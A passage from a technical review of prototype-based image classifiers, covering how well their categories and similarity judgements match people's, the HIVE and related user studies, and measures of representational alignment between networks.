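A label gives each image one class, but people may disagree about what the image shows. If 60% of people see a dog in a blurry photograph and 40% see a cat, a network that predicts this split has learned something its labels didn't contain.

Battleday and colleagues collected 511,400 such judgements from 2,570 people, about 50 for each of 10,000 small photographs in CIFAR-10. People agreed on most images. They most often confused dogs with cats, horses with deer, and cars with trucks. The researchers then tried to predict the answers with prototype and exemplar models, using five ways of turning an image into numbers: the raw pixels, a hand-designed description of edges, the codes of a network trained without labels, and the codes of two ordinary classifiers, AlexNet and DenseNet.

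The choice of code mattered much more than the choice of model. The codes from the two classifiers predicted people's answers well, and the other three codes predicted them poorly. The network trained without labels did poorly even though it used convolutional layers, as the classifiers did. This supports the view that labels supply much of the human structure. The best models had further help from people, because Battleday and colleagues used some of the human answers to adjust the importance of each dimension, then tested the models on other images.

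Prototype models did about as well as exemplar models, contrary to most laboratory results. Simulations suggested that this was because the images varied along many dimensions. When items vary along only a few, a prototype model can't draw a complicated boundary, so an exemplar model does better if it has enough examples. When there are many dimensions, simple boundaries can separate even complicated categories, and the two models perform equally well. Classifier codes also favour prototypes, because training arranges them so that simple boundaries will work. But the models were similarly matched on pixels and edges, which have no such bias.

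In that study, the codes were fixed before the categorisation models were added, but Singh and colleagues trained the encoder and the centres together, as in the 2018 network but without a decoder or clustering terms. They trained only on the ordinary CIFAR-10 labels, then measured how closely the predicted probabilities matched the way people's answers were split between categories. The table shows averages over ten runs with two encoders. The mismatch is the cross-entropy between the human and predicted probabilities, so lower is better.

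| Final stage | All-CNN accuracy | All-CNN mismatch | ResNet accuracy | ResNet mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary linear layer | 92.3% | 0.78 | 90.3% | 0.88 |
| One prototype per class | 92.3% | 0.55 | 90.3% | 0.72 |
| Several centres per class | 92.5% | 0.45 | 90.4% | 0.72 |
| One centre per training image | 92.1% | 0.57 | 90.2% | 0.74 |

The networks with centres matched people better at almost the same accuracy. A ResNet from an earlier study, trained directly on human answers, reached 0.35. The row for several centres reports only the result for the best number of centres, which gives it some advantage.

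These results are the most direct support for the idea that prototypes make a network more human-like, but the centres may have helped mainly by making the probabilities less extreme. Cross-entropy heavily penalises overconfidence. For the photograph that 60% of people call a dog and 40% a cat, a network that gives 99% and 1% has a mismatch of 1.85, while one that gives 80% and 20% has a mismatch of 0.78, although both rate dog as more likely than cat.

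The row for one prototype per class makes this more plausible. Such a layer can draw almost exactly the same boundaries as a linear layer, so a richer representation of categories can't explain its better score. When Singh and colleagues made the layer more flexible by giving each category its own spread, the mismatch with the All-CNN encoder rose from 0.55 to between 0.63 and 0.67. A fairer test would adjust each network's overall confidence to fit the human data before comparing the networks.

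### Category trees

People also arrange categories in levels. A dalmatian is a dog and a dog is an animal, and people usually name things at the middle level, which Rosch called the basic level. Tucker and Shah's concept subspace network can represent such levels, with one set of prototypes for each. It compares an image with each set separately, using only the part of the image's code that lies in the flat sheet through that set.

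The training loss can make two sheets parallel or perpendicular. To measure how well they line up, Tucker and Shah take perpendicular directions of length 1 that span each sheet, and average the squared cosines of the angles between them:

$$\text{alignment} = \frac{1}{mn} \sum_{i,\,j} (\mathbf{u}_i \cdot \mathbf{v}_j)^2$$

Here $\mathbf{u}_1, \dots, \mathbf{u}_m$ are the directions of one sheet and $\mathbf{v}_1, \dots, \mathbf{v}_n$ those of the other. For two lines, the value is 1 if they are parallel, 0.25 if they meet at 60° and 0 if they are perpendicular. Parallel sheets suit a hierarchy, because moving a code from "bird" towards "dog" should also move it from "toucan" towards "pug".

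Tucker and Shah tested whether the clusters follow human categories using CIFAR-100, whose 100 classes come in 20 groups of five. Their network had 100 prototypes for the classes and 20 for the groups. After training, they joined all the prototypes and the origin into the tree with the shortest total length, then counted how many links they would have to add or delete to obtain the official tree. The average over ten runs was 11.2 changes. Correcting one misplaced link takes a deletion and an addition, so about six of the 120 links were wrong. A rival hierarchical prototype network needed 165 changes and an untrained network needed 200. With a deeper, five-level tree, Tucker and Shah's network needed 6 changes, compared with 258 for an untrained one.

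The network also classified better than its rival, with 76% of classes and 85% of groups correct, compared with 71% and 80%. With a penalty of 2 for mistakes within a group and 4 for other mistakes, its average penalty per image was 0.76, compared with 0.97 for the rival. Most of this difference comes from making fewer mistakes, since the average penalty per mistake was only slightly lower (about 3.2, compared with 3.3).

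Training gave the network the correct class and group for every image, so the tree isn't evidence that the network discovered a human taxonomy. It shows that the network stored the taxonomy in the distances between its prototypes, where people can read it. The network did much the same when digits were grouped into odd and even, which has little to do with their appearance. The resulting tree was only 3.4 changes from the official one. When clothes were grouped into tops, shoes and other items, the tree matched the official one exactly.

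The same method can keep a category from influencing the classification. Tucker and Shah trained a network to predict people's income and set the sheet for income at right angles to the one for sex. The network predicted income with 85% accuracy. A linear classifier used to recover a person's sex from the codes was right 67% of the time, no better than always guessing the more common sex.

Another experiment used recordings of eight people reaching to place a bolt in one of eight holes. A network without constraints predicted the hole with 81% accuracy, but could also identify the person more than 60% of the time. Making the subspaces for holes and people perpendicular reduced the accuracy for holes to 41%. Adding a parallel subspace for the left and right halves of the row raised it to 55%. In each case, the designers decided which categories would shape the latent space and how those categories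 would relate.

Ordinary networks don't seem to learn a human-like hierarchy of categories from fine-grained labels alone. In one comparison using pictures of animals, described in the 2021 review, people clearly separated primates from other animals but a network's codes did not. In a later experiment, Peterson and colleagues trained networks with basic-level labels such as "dog" as well as specific ones such as "dalmatian". The codes then formed a more human-like hierarchy, and the networks were more likely to extend a new name to the whole basic-level category, as people do.

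## Do people and networks see the same similarities?

A network can sort images into the same categories as people but compare them differently. For example, a bird-watcher may recognize a sparrow in a photograph by the shape of its head, while a classifier labels it a sparrow because of a texture that nobody notices. An explanation by prototypes puts two pictures side by side, so it helps only if the person looking at them can see what makes them alike.

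Most of the evidence comes from experiments on ProtoPNet and related networks between 2021 and 2023. A few studies from 2025 and 2026 tested newer designs, but to answer different questions.

### A condition with two directions

Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021) stated in *This Looks Like That... Does it?* that such an explanation requires the network to give two image patches a high similarity score if and only if they look similar to a person.

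If the network gives a high similarity score to two patches that look very different to people, such as a belly and a head, the explanation is baffling. The person learns only that the network computed a match.

The opposite failure is harder to notice. Someone who sees a red-crowned head beside a prototype of another red-crowned head will expect the next red crown to match too. If the score actually depended on the graininess of the photograph, a sharper picture of the same bird could score low, and the person could not have predicted this from the explanation.

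Hoffmann and colleagues compare this to one person explaining a judgement to another. Pointing out a resemblance helps only if the listener finds the two things similar for the same reasons. If the network's similarity scores have a different basis from a person's judgements, the person would have to interpret the encoder's output, which the prototypes were meant to make unnecessary.

The condition is too strict if taken literally, because similarity comes in degrees, people disagree about it, and a single counterexample would falsify an "if and only if" claim. It is more useful to know how often the condition fails and on what kinds of images.

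### Noise that moves a match

To test the first direction, Hoffmann and colleagues trained ProtoPNets on the bird photographs, using three different encoders. They took a correctly classified photograph in which a prototype of a head matched the bird's head. Then they searched for a slight change $\delta$ to the pixels that would move the match to the belly:

$$\max_{\delta}\ \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{b \in B} s_b(\mathbf{x}+\delta) \;-\; \frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{h \in H} s_h(\mathbf{x}+\delta) \qquad \text{with } |\delta_i| \le \frac{8}{255}$$

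Here $s_b$ is the prototype's similarity score at position $b$, and $H$ and $B$ are the sets of positions on the head and belly. Each pixel could change by at most about 3% of the range from black to white, which people don't notice. In one example, the head prototype ended up matching the belly better than it had matched the head. The network still classified all the altered photographs correctly, so checking only its answers would not have revealed the problem.

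The researchers then measured how often this works, using 200 correctly classified photographs for each of two encoders. They tried to move each photograph's five best-matching prototypes and used a lenient criterion, counting a success if any of the five then matched another place better than the original one. They succeeded on 99.5% of the photographs with a ResNet-18 encoder and 93% with a ResNet-34.

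Crafted noise can fool most neural networks, and Hoffmann and colleagues call this result "not overly surprising". It matters if someone wants to deceive the people who read the explanations. But it is weak evidence of how networks handle ordinary photographs, because such noise hardly ever arises by chance.

### Compressed photographs

Hoffmann and colleagues' other test is more realistic. They picked 100 of the 200 bird species at random and applied heavy JPEG compression to all the training photographs of those species, which leaves faint artefacts that people barely see. Something similar could happen by accident if, for example, two hospitals supplied scans of different diseases and saved them in different formats.

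They then took compressed test photographs that the network classified correctly, noted the best-matching prototype for each, and gave the network the uncompressed originals. The two versions look almost the same to people, but the prototype's score dropped sharply, and the prototypes that had matched best were generally no longer the best matches.

Accuracy with the ResNet-18 encoder also fell, from 80.2% when the test photographs were compressed in the same way as the training photographs to 44.8% when none were. Half of the species had never had compressed photographs, so the whole loss must have come from the other half, where accuracy fell by about 71 percentage points. The network had evidently learned to use the compression artefacts to identify the species. Yet its explanations showed one bird's head beside another, which would have seemed reasonable to a person looking at them.

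Hoffmann and colleagues tried a fix for each problem. They used adversarial training against the noise, which means the network learns from images that already contain harmful noise. This cut the success rate of their attack from 99.5% to 34% with one encoder and from 93% to 27% with the other. To address the artefacts, they compressed each training image with a probability of 50%, regardless of species, so that compression no longer indicated the species. The scores became much less erratic, but some of the problem remained. The table gives the percentage of uncompressed test photographs that each network classified correctly.

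| Encoder | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | Random compression |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 75.8 | 56.3 | 76.3 |
| ResNet-34 | 79.6 | 58.8 | 77.7 |
| VGG-19 | 76.4 | not tested | 76.3 |

Hoffmann and colleagues report that both repairs reduce accuracy, adversarial training by about 20 points and random compression by at most two. However, designers can use random compression only if they already suspect that compression is a problem. Hoffmann and colleagues expect other kinds of noise, such as the speckle in ultrasound images, to cause similar trouble.

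### Asking people to judge the matches

These tests relied on the researchers' own view of what looks alike. In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) asked other people. The final version, published in 2022, covers 19 studies with 50 participants each, 950 in all. The participants were online workers in the United States, most of whom knew little about machine learning.

Two of the methods they tested use prototypes. One was a ProtoPNet that Hoffmann and colleagues had trained. The other was ProtoTree, a decision tree with a prototype at each branching point. The network takes one branch if it finds the prototype in the image and the other if it doesn't, until it reaches a class.

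Participants rated from 1 to 4 how similar each prototype was to the matching region of a photograph, without seeing the network's scores. For ProtoTree, their ratings barely correlated with the network's scores (0.06). Part of the reason may be that the scores hardly vary. In one ProtoTree explanation reproduced in Elhadri and colleagues' survey, the scores range only from 0.960 to 0.993. If most scores were bunched like this, the correlation would be low even if the network's matches were roughly the same as people's.

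The evidence on ProtoPNet is weaker than later papers suggest. Its scores aren't comparable between images, so the researchers used rank correlations, which were −0.25 (p = 0.49) in one study and −0.52 (p = 0.12) in another. A negative correlation here probably means that people and the network agree. The *Supplementary material for "HIVE"* reports "no significant negative correlation" and takes this as a sign of a gap between them, which makes sense only on that reading. The reading would be right if rank 1 stood for the network's best match, because agreement would then pair low rank numbers with high human ratings.

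The p-values also fit a sample of ten points, presumably one for each rank. With ten points, a correlation has to be stronger than about 0.63 to reach the usual 5% threshold. A value of −0.52 could therefore reflect fairly good agreement that the sample was too small to confirm. The study didn't establish whether people and ProtoPNet agree.

Two other tasks show more clearly how well the explanations worked. In one, participants saw ProtoPNet's explanations for the four most probable species and picked the correct species 54.5% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. The task used only photographs that ProtoPNet had classified correctly, so someone who compared patches as the network does should nearly always have been right. In the other, participants had to make the last two decisions in a ProtoTree themselves, and were right 33.8% of the time.

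People did follow the intended method. They rated the similarity of ProtoPNet prototypes at 2.9 on average for the species they chose and about 2 for the species they rejected. But their own similarity judgments often led them to a different species.

In the other task, participants saw one prediction with its explanation and judged whether it was correct. Half of the predictions were wrong, and participants believed 53.6% of ProtoPNet's wrong ones. With two kinds of heatmap explanation, they believed 67.2% and 57.6% of the wrong predictions for the same bird photographs. Kim, Meister and colleagues describe this tendency to believe wrong predictions as confirmation bias. But none of the 19 studies showed predictions without any explanation, so people may simply tend to trust a computer's answer.

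Participants still valued the explanations. On average, they wanted a model without explanations to be 6.2 points more accurate before they would prefer it for low-risk uses, and 10.9 points more accurate for high-risk uses such as self-driving cars. But after they learned their own scores, their ratings of how well they understood the model fell from 3.8 to 3.5 out of 5.

### Comparisons of several designs

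*Towards Human-Interpretable Prototypes for Visual Assessment of Image Classification Models* (Sinhamahapatra, Heidemann and colleagues, 2022) reports a smaller study with 15 people and ten everyday classes, such as snowmobiles. Participants saw the prototypes of a class and guessed the class. They were right 98% of the time for ProtoPNet and 55% for ProtoTree, whose prototypes don't each belong to a single class. ProtoPNet's patches often showed the whole object, which made guessing easy. Even so, participants found only 27% of its prototypes, and 20% of ProtoTree's, totally useful for identifying the class.

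The researchers also found poor matches by eye. A ProtoPNet prototype of a snowmobile's skis matched wheels, tracks and even whole vehicles in other photographs. When they cropped a photograph of a western grebe to its head, two of the three best-matching prototypes came from other species. People would easily recognize the cropped head as the same one, so this is a failure of the second direction without any noise or compression. When the researchers repeated the test with ProtoTree, its path to its answer stayed the same.

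A year later, Davoodi, Mohammadizadehsamakosh and Komeili (2023) published a larger comparison, *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers*, which tested six designs on birds, cars, and a set of cats, dogs and their wild relatives. They thought HIVE's 1-to-4 ratings were unreliable because people interpret such scales differently, so they showed participants two items at a time and asked them to choose the better one, both or neither.

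They asked whether the prototype marks a part that identifies the subject, whether the matching region of a new image shows the same thing as the prototype, and whether people can predict the network's decision from its explanation. The table gives the percentages of prototypes people accepted, matches they found similar, and decisions they predicted correctly.

| Design | Prototype acceptable | Match looks similar | Decision predicted |
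|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 65.5 | 40.4 | 96.0 |
| Deformable ProtoPNet | 60.3 | 35.0 | 89.9 |
| SPARROW | 51.8 | 36.7 | 85.4 |
| ProtoTree | 89.6 | 35.0 | not tested |
| TesNet | 95.2 | 43.0 | 92.9 |
| ProtoPool | 61.1 | 31.7 | 48.8 |

People found fewer than half of the matches similar, even for the best design. TesNet keeps the prototypes of each class at right angles to one another. Nearly all of its prototypes were acceptable, but over half of its matches still looked wrong. Four of the five later designs did worse than ProtoPNet on similarity.

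Davoodi and colleagues also included ACE, a method that cuts images into segments and clusters them by the codes of an ordinary network. People judged 30.6% of the pairs from the same cluster to be similar. By this measure, ProtoPNet's matches were only about ten percentage points better than those of a network not trained to use prototypes.

The wording of the instructions may have lowered all of these figures. Participants were asked to select the pair whose regions were closer to each other, and to choose "Both" if both pairs were similar. Some may have picked only the better of two good pairs. This would affect every design, so the ranking is more reliable than the percentages.

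The high scores in the last column are consistent with the low ones beside them, because that task didn't require participants to judge similarity. They saw the ten best-matching prototypes, the network's relative confidence in each match, and a number for the class each prototype belonged to. They could predict the decision without looking at the birds, by noting which number came up most often and with the highest confidence. In HIVE, where people had to judge the similarities themselves, they found the right species only 54.5% of the time. The tasks differ in other ways too, but the contrast suggests that people are much better at predicting a decision from the network's confidence values than at judging similarity the way the network does.

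Davoodi and colleagues also explain why a network can be accurate when its matches look wrong. An image only has to be closer to the right prototype than to the others, even if it isn't close to any of them. They trained a TesNet with just seven prototypes, one for each kind of animal. It classified about 88% of the images correctly, but its matches had very little resemblance to the prototypes.

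### Proposed repairs

Some designers have tried to narrow the gap by helping people learn what the network treats as similar. ProtoConcepts, for example, shows several patches for each prototype so that people can look for what the patches have in common. Elhadri and colleagues point out that people still have to guess the concept.

Other designs change what the network compares. LucidPPN separates colour from shape and texture, so an explanation can at least show whether colour produced the match. *Interpretable Image Classification with Differentiable Prototypes Assignment* (Rymarczyk, Struski and colleagues, 2021) presents ProtoPool, which subtracts a prototype's average similarity across the image from its highest similarity. In one example, the highest is 6.10 and the average is 0.52, which gives a score of 5.58. A prototype that matches sky across the whole image would score close to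 zero, which encourages the network to use more distinctive features.

Rymarczyk and colleagues asked 40 people to rate how salient the highlighted features were, from 1 to 5. ProtoPool averaged 3.66, compared with 2.85 for a version without the subtraction and 2.87 for ProtoTree. But a feature can be salient without resembling the prototype, and in the 2023 comparison ProtoPool's matches were the least similar of the six designs. That comparison may have been somewhat unfair to ProtoPool, which classified only half of the cars correctly there.

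A third approach uses people's judgements directly. R3 trains a separate model to predict which prototypes people prefer, then uses it to reweight, replace and retrain the prototypes. In ProtoPDebug, people flag prototypes that respond to the wrong thing, and an extra loss term discourages the network from learning them again. *Personalized Interpretability* (2025) lets people split a prototype if they find its patches inconsistent. They sort the patches into two concepts, and the network replaces the original with one prototype for each. In a user study, participants judged whether the new prototypes were more consistent than the old one.

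Elhadri and colleagues warn that such feedback can reduce accuracy if useful features don't match people's intuitions, and that malicious feedback could corrupt the network. The feedback also mostly addresses one direction of the condition. People can reject a bad match when they see it, but explanations don't show them patches that they would find alike and that the network scored as different. A reviewer also wouldn't have objected to the heads in the compression test, because the heads looked fine.

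Finding those failures requires changing the image and measuring the score again. Elhadri and colleagues recommend this, for instance changing only the colour of a patch to see whether the prototype still responds. Such a test shows what the network computed, which a language model's written description may not.

### Studies from 2025 and 2026

Newer designs often start from a vision foundation model, a large encoder trained on a huge number of images. *Tell me why* (2025) describes one such classifier and a study of whether its prototypes are consistent. For each prototype, the researchers randomly drew 50 images in which it had contributed to the prediction. On average, 86% of a prototype's images fitted a single human category, such as "beak" or "human", and 17 prototypes were perfectly consistent. The researchers didn't test whether the prototypes helped people understand a particular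 prediction. According to the paper, practical uses, such as in medicine, would need a more complex study with protocols like HIVE's.

Borycki and colleagues use an image generator to illustrate an ordinary classifier. They asked people to rate how much the generated prototypes resembled an input image. In another task, participants chose between an explanation based on the classes that the image activated most and one based on random classes. The results suggested that the prototypes contained useful information about the class, but some of the resemblance may come from the generator rather than the classifier.

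The most direct recent comparison is in *DisParQ* (2026), which also builds on foundation models. Participants compared its prototypes with those of PIP-Net and a method called CFM, using the same images and style of display for all three, and rated the *DisParQ* prototypes the most consistent by a statistically significant margin. In a second task, modelled on HIVE, they predicted the model's reasoning from its explanations by retrieving parts. They were right 69% of the time with *DisParQ*, 60% with PIP-Net and 52% with CFM, all better than chance, and *DisParQ* did best on every dataset.

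These results suggest that newer prototypes are easier for people to recognise and use. They don't show how much of the older gap has closed, because none of the studies repeated the 2023 similarity test, and 69% in a retrieval task can't be compared with 43% of matches judged similar. Consistency ratings also test only whether people see a similarity among patches that the network has already grouped together. The retrieval task comes closer to testing whether the network matches what people find similar, because people have to apply their own idea of the prototype to a new case. Elhadri and colleagues, who surveyed work up to 2025, conclude that the gap between human and computed similarity "remains unresolved".

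### What carries over to whole-image prototypes

None of these studies tested a network that compares whole images and decodes its prototypes. Hoffmann and colleagues cite the 2018 network among the methods their warning covers, but they experimented only on ProtoPNet. The 2018 network's prototypes have no position in the image, so a match can't move from head to belly, but noise could still make a different prototype the nearest one.

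The decoder gives some protection that ProtoPNet lacks. The bound on how far a decoded prototype can be from a training image has a counterpart for any two images $\mathbf{x}$ and $\mathbf{x}'$, with the same constant $C$:

$$\|\mathbf{x} - \mathbf{x}'\| \le \|\mathbf{x} - g(f(\mathbf{x}))\| + C\,\|f(\mathbf{x}) - f(\mathbf{x}')\| + \|g(f(\mathbf{x}')) - \mathbf{x}'\|$$

The first and last terms are the reconstruction errors of the two images. If two digits have the same code and each has the average error of 2.05, the images can differ by at most 4.1, or about 15% per pixel. Images with nearly identical codes must therefore look fairly similar, as long as the network reconstructs both well. People can check how well it does so by comparing each image with its reconstruction. If noise had moved a 6 to the code of a 0, the decoder would draw a 0, and the mismatch would be obvious.

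The bound doesn't work in the other direction. Two digits that look the same to people can have quite different codes, because the loss doesn't limit how quickly the encoder's output changes. In the opening example, the 6 lay 0.39 from its nearest prototype and 0.84 from the 0 (squared distances of 0.15 and 0.70). Its code would have to move by at least 0.22 before the 0 could be as close. Noise of 8/255 per pixel changes a digit image by up to 0.88, so to move the code that far, the encoder would only have to turn each unit of change in the image into about a quarter of a unit in the code. Li and colleagues trained on slightly distorted digits, which should make the codes more stable under those distortions but not necessarily under others.

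Compression artefacts could also mislead people here. The encoder would tend to record them if they helped to predict the class, but the decoder would tend to leave them out, because such faint marks hardly affect the squared error. The decoded prototype would then look like a clean 6, even though an image's distance from it depended partly on how someone had saved the file.

It is also unclear how well the human results carry over to the 2018 network. Most people know the ten digits but can't tell 200 bird species apart, so they would probably find a decoded 6 more familiar than a patch of a Brewer's sparrow. However, the 2018 network has few prototypes, like the seven-prototype TesNet whose matches looked poor. Its clustering term $R_2$ does pull images towards their nearest prototype, though.

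Researchers could test this with a version of the 2023 experiment. They would show people a digit and two decoded prototypes, ask which prototype the digit resembles more, and compare the answers with the network's distances. Some pairs of prototypes should come from the same class, such as two of the three 6s, because people could otherwise answer by reading the digit.

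## Why can two accurate networks represent the same things differently?

Two networks trained for the same task can differ in which images they represent as similar, just as a network can differ from people. Even when the similarities between images are the same in both networks, each can misclassify all of the other's codes, so whether the two count as aligned depends on what researchers measure.

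### Four measures of alignment

Tucker and colleagues proposed two measures for systems that consist of an encoder and a classifier. Semantic alignment compares the codes themselves. If systems A and B have encoders $e_A$ and $e_B$, and there are $n$ inputs, it is

$$a_S = -\,\frac{\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \|e_A(x_i)-e_B(x_i)\|^2}{\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_i\sum_j \|e_A(x_i)-e_B(x_j)\|^2}$$

The top of the fraction is the average squared distance between the two systems' codes for the same input. The bottom is the same average taken over all pairs of inputs, and dividing by it cancels out the overall size of the numbers. Identical codes score 0. A score of −1 means that two codes for the same input are no closer than codes for random inputs, and scores below −1 are possible. Researchers can't compute this for a person, because nobody can write down a person's code as a list of numbers. The measure also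 counts every coordinate equally, including any that the classifiers ignore.

Pragmatic alignment exchanges the parts. A encodes the inputs and B classifies the codes, then the other way round, and the score is the average accuracy:

$$a_P = \frac{1}{2n}\sum_i \Big(\mathbb{1}[c_B(e_A(x_i)) = y_i] + \mathbb{1}[c_A(e_B(x_i)) = y_i]\Big)$$

Here $c_A$ and $c_B$ are the classifiers, and $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 otherwise. A person can take the place of either system, since the score depends only on the answers. But differences between the codes affect the score only if they are large enough to change the assigned class.

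Representational similarity analysis (RSA), a method from neuroscience, lists the distances between all pairs of inputs in each system (4,950 distances for 100 images) and correlates the two lists. It never compares a code from A with a code from B, so the systems can have different numbers of dimensions, and one of them can be a person who has rated similarities. For the same reason, a perfect score doesn't mean B could classify A's codes. Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023), in *Getting Aligned on Representational Alignment*, distinguish measuring how far two systems agree from bridging the systems, which means finding a map that brings their codes into a shared space. They also mention the philosopher John Locke, who considered whether anyone could discover that two people experience colours differently. If one person's experiences were a rotated copy of the other's, both would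 give the same similarity ratings, and RSA would find no difference.

Odd-one-out accuracy is how often a network and a person pick the same image from a set of three. The person picks the image that differs most from the other two. The network's choice is the image left out of the pair with the most similar codes, measured by the cosine of the angle between them. *Human Alignment of Neural Network Representations* (Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues, 2022) used 1.46 million human choices among photographs of 1,854 kinds of object. Most people would pick the candelabra from a cat, a dog and a candelabra, but a knife, a table and a candelabra have no obvious odd one out. Because people disagree, even a perfect predictor would be right only about 67% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. The measure records which pair is closest but not by how much.

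### The same square, turned by 90 degrees

Suppose system A encodes four classes at the corners of a square and has a prototype at each corner. System B uses the same square, rotated 90 degrees anticlockwise.

| Class | A's code | B's code | B's answer for A's code | A's answer for B's code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 4 | 2 |
| 2 | (0, 1) | (−1, 0) | 1 | 3 |
| 3 | (−1, 0) | (0, −1) | 2 | 4 |
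| 4 | (0, −1) | (1, 0) | 3 | 1 |

Each system classifies its own codes perfectly. Exchanging codes gives the wrong class every time, so pragmatic alignment is 0.

For every class, A's code and B's code are a squared distance of 2 apart. The squared distances from any of A's codes to B's four codes are 0, 2, 2 and 4, which also average 2. Semantic alignment is therefore −2/2 = −1, no better than for random pairs.

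However, the distance tables are identical. In both systems, neighbouring corners are 1.41 apart and opposite corners are 2 apart, so the correlation is 1. Both systems would also pick the same odd one out from any three images. For example, given two images of class 1 and one of class 2, both would pick the image of class 2. With three different classes, two pairs would tie for closest, but any small variation in the codes would break the tie the same way in both systems, because B is an exact rotated copy of A.

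With smaller rotations, pragmatic alignment can be high even when the latent spaces are so mismatched that one more small change would cause errors. For a rotation by an angle $\theta$, semantic alignment is $\cos\theta - 1$. At 44 degrees, semantic alignment is −0.28, but pragmatic alignment is 100% because each code is still slightly closer to the right prototype than to the next one. At 46 degrees, semantic alignment is only slightly lower, at −0.31, but pragmatic alignment is 0. Tucker and colleagues did find that the two measures correlate in their experiments.

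### Why training doesn't choose an orientation

Take any trained prototype case network and any rotation or reflection of its latent space, written as a matrix $Q$ with $Q^\top Q = I$. Then build a second network with

$$f'(\mathbf{x}) = Q f(\mathbf{x}) \qquad \mathbf{p}'_j = Q\mathbf{p}_j \qquad g'(\mathbf{z}) = g(Q^\top \mathbf{z})$$

and the same classification weights $W$. The encoder and the prototypes turn together, and the decoder turns each code back before drawing it. Rotations don't change lengths, so

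$$\|f'(\mathbf{x}) - \mathbf{p}'_j\|^2 = \|Q(f(\mathbf{x}) - \mathbf{p}_j)\|^2 = \|f(\mathbf{x}) - \mathbf{p}_j\|^2$$

The classification error $E$ and the clustering terms $R_1$ and $R_2$ depend on the codes only through these distances, so they stay the same. The reconstruction error $R$ stays the same because $g'(f'(\mathbf{x})) = g(Q^\top Q f(\mathbf{x})) = g(f(\mathbf{x}))$. The two networks therefore have exactly the same loss, and training doesn't favor either one. The random starting weights largely determine which orientation a network ends up with. More data wouldn't single out one orientation, because the equality holds for every possible image.

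Shifting the whole latent space also has no effect on the loss, but changing its scale does. Halving all the coordinates, multiplying $W$ by four and adjusting the decoder leaves $E$ and $R$ unchanged but cuts $R_1$ and $R_2$ to a quarter. The loss is therefore lower with small codes and large weights, which may partly explain why the digit network's weights are so large. Two networks that stop training at different times could differ in scale as well as orientation.

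The derivation assumes that the encoder can produce the rotated codes. In the 2018 digit network, a sigmoid keeps every coordinate between 0 and 1, so the codes must lie inside a cube, and most rotations would move parts of the cube outside its original boundaries. The only changes that map the cube exactly onto itself are reordering the coordinates, flipping a coordinate by replacing $z_i$ with $1 - z_i$, and combinations of these. The encoder can flip a coordinate by reversing the signs of the weights and bias that produce it, because $1 - \sigma(a) = \sigma(-a)$.

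Turning the square by 90 degrees is the same as swapping the coordinates and then flipping one of them, so the example still works if it is shrunk to fit the space between 0 and 1. A 30-degree turn would not map that space onto itself. Swapping the coordinates without flipping either one exchanges the codes of classes 1 and 2 and those of classes 3 and 4, which again gives a semantic alignment of −1 and a pragmatic alignment of 0.

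The convolutional layers narrow the choice further. The digit network's 40 numbers form ten 2-by-2 feature maps, each with its own filters in the encoder and decoder. Reordering the maps, along with their filters and the matching coordinates of the prototypes, always gives an exactly equivalent network, and there are 10! = 3,628,800 possible orders. Flipping a map is less exact, because the decoder would need a correction that varies near the edges of the image, but it has only one bias per output map.

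Other rotations are possible if the codes stay far enough from the walls of the cube. If all codes and prototypes lay within 0.5 of its centre, every rotation about the centre would keep them inside. The digit network's codes and prototypes are too spread out for that guarantee, because the 6 from the opening example is 1.3 from one of the prototypes and the safe region is only 1 across. The encoder's earlier layers would also have to produce the rotation, since nothing after the sigmoid can. The rotated network would have the same loss, but training might be less likely to find it.

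### Differences that no rotation removes

The simplest cause of a deeper difference is training on different labels. Suppose system C has learned only to separate classes 1 and 2 from classes 3 and 4, much as a network might separate odd digits from even ones. It places one pair at (1, 0) and the other at (−1, 0). Its distances are 0 within a pair and 2 between pairs, and they correlate with A's distances at only 0.5. Rotation cannot improve the correlation, because classes 1 and 2 share a code. A decoder would keep their codes from merging completely, but they could still lie much closer together than in A.

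Networks can also represent things differently because their training data differ. When Hoffmann and colleagues compressed the photographs of only some bird species, their networks learned to use the compression marks. Encoding such marks would not help a network trained on clean copies.

Muttenthaler and colleagues found that training data and training objective strongly affected odd-one-out accuracy, while architecture and size barely affected it. ResNet-50 networks trained with different objectives differed substantially in this accuracy, but networks with different architectures and the same objective were similar, even when their ImageNet accuracy differed a lot. Overall, ImageNet accuracy had a correlation of only 0.099 with how well a network predicted people's choices.

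A rotation couldn't have closed this gap, because it doesn't change any cosine similarity. But a learned linear transformation, which can also stretch some directions and shrink others, helped considerably. Muttenthaler and colleagues fitted it to some of the human choices, and it improved the match on new images and on two other datasets, in which people had arranged pictures on a screen by similarity. So the codes already contained much of the information that people used, but weighted it differently. This information was easier to recover for food and animals, which the networks represented well, than for sports equipment and objects related to royalty, which they represented poorly.

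Accurate networks can also differ in how they represent features that the task doesn't depend on. For example, A could have a third coordinate that is always 0, and system D could be a copy of A except that its third coordinate is 2 for images with bold strokes and −2 for thin ones. If all prototypes have a third coordinate of 0, stroke thickness adds 4 to the squared distance from an image to every prototype in D, so it doesn't affect the class, like the part of the code that Tucker and Shah found to be irrelevant. Each system can classify the other's codes perfectly, so pragmatic alignment is 100%. But if half the images are bold, semantic alignment is −0.67. Among a thin 1, a bold 1 and a thin 2, the odd one out is the 2 in A and the bold 1 in D.

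The decoder in a prototype case network limits this freedom, because the network can't redraw an image well unless the code includes stroke thickness. But the decoder doesn't determine how far apart bold and thin digits must lie in the latent space.

### When outputs determine the codes

Two networks that agree on every probability, not just on the winning class, have less room to differ. Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, proved this for networks whose score for class $k$ is the dot product $\mathbf{w}_k \cdot \mathbf{z}$ of a weight vector and the code. Suppose a second network, with weights $\mathbf{w}'_k$ and codes $\mathbf{z}'$, gives the same probabilities for every input. Dividing the probability of class $k$ by that of class 1 cancels the bottom of the softmax. Taking logarithms then gives

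$$(\mathbf{w}_k - \mathbf{w}_1)\cdot\mathbf{z} = (\mathbf{w}'_k - \mathbf{w}'_1)\cdot\mathbf{z}'$$

Each further class supplies another equation. Stacking the weight differences as the rows of matrices $D$ and $D'$ gives $D\mathbf{z} = D'\mathbf{z}'$. If both matrices are invertible, then

$$\mathbf{z}' = D'^{-1}D\,\mathbf{z}$$

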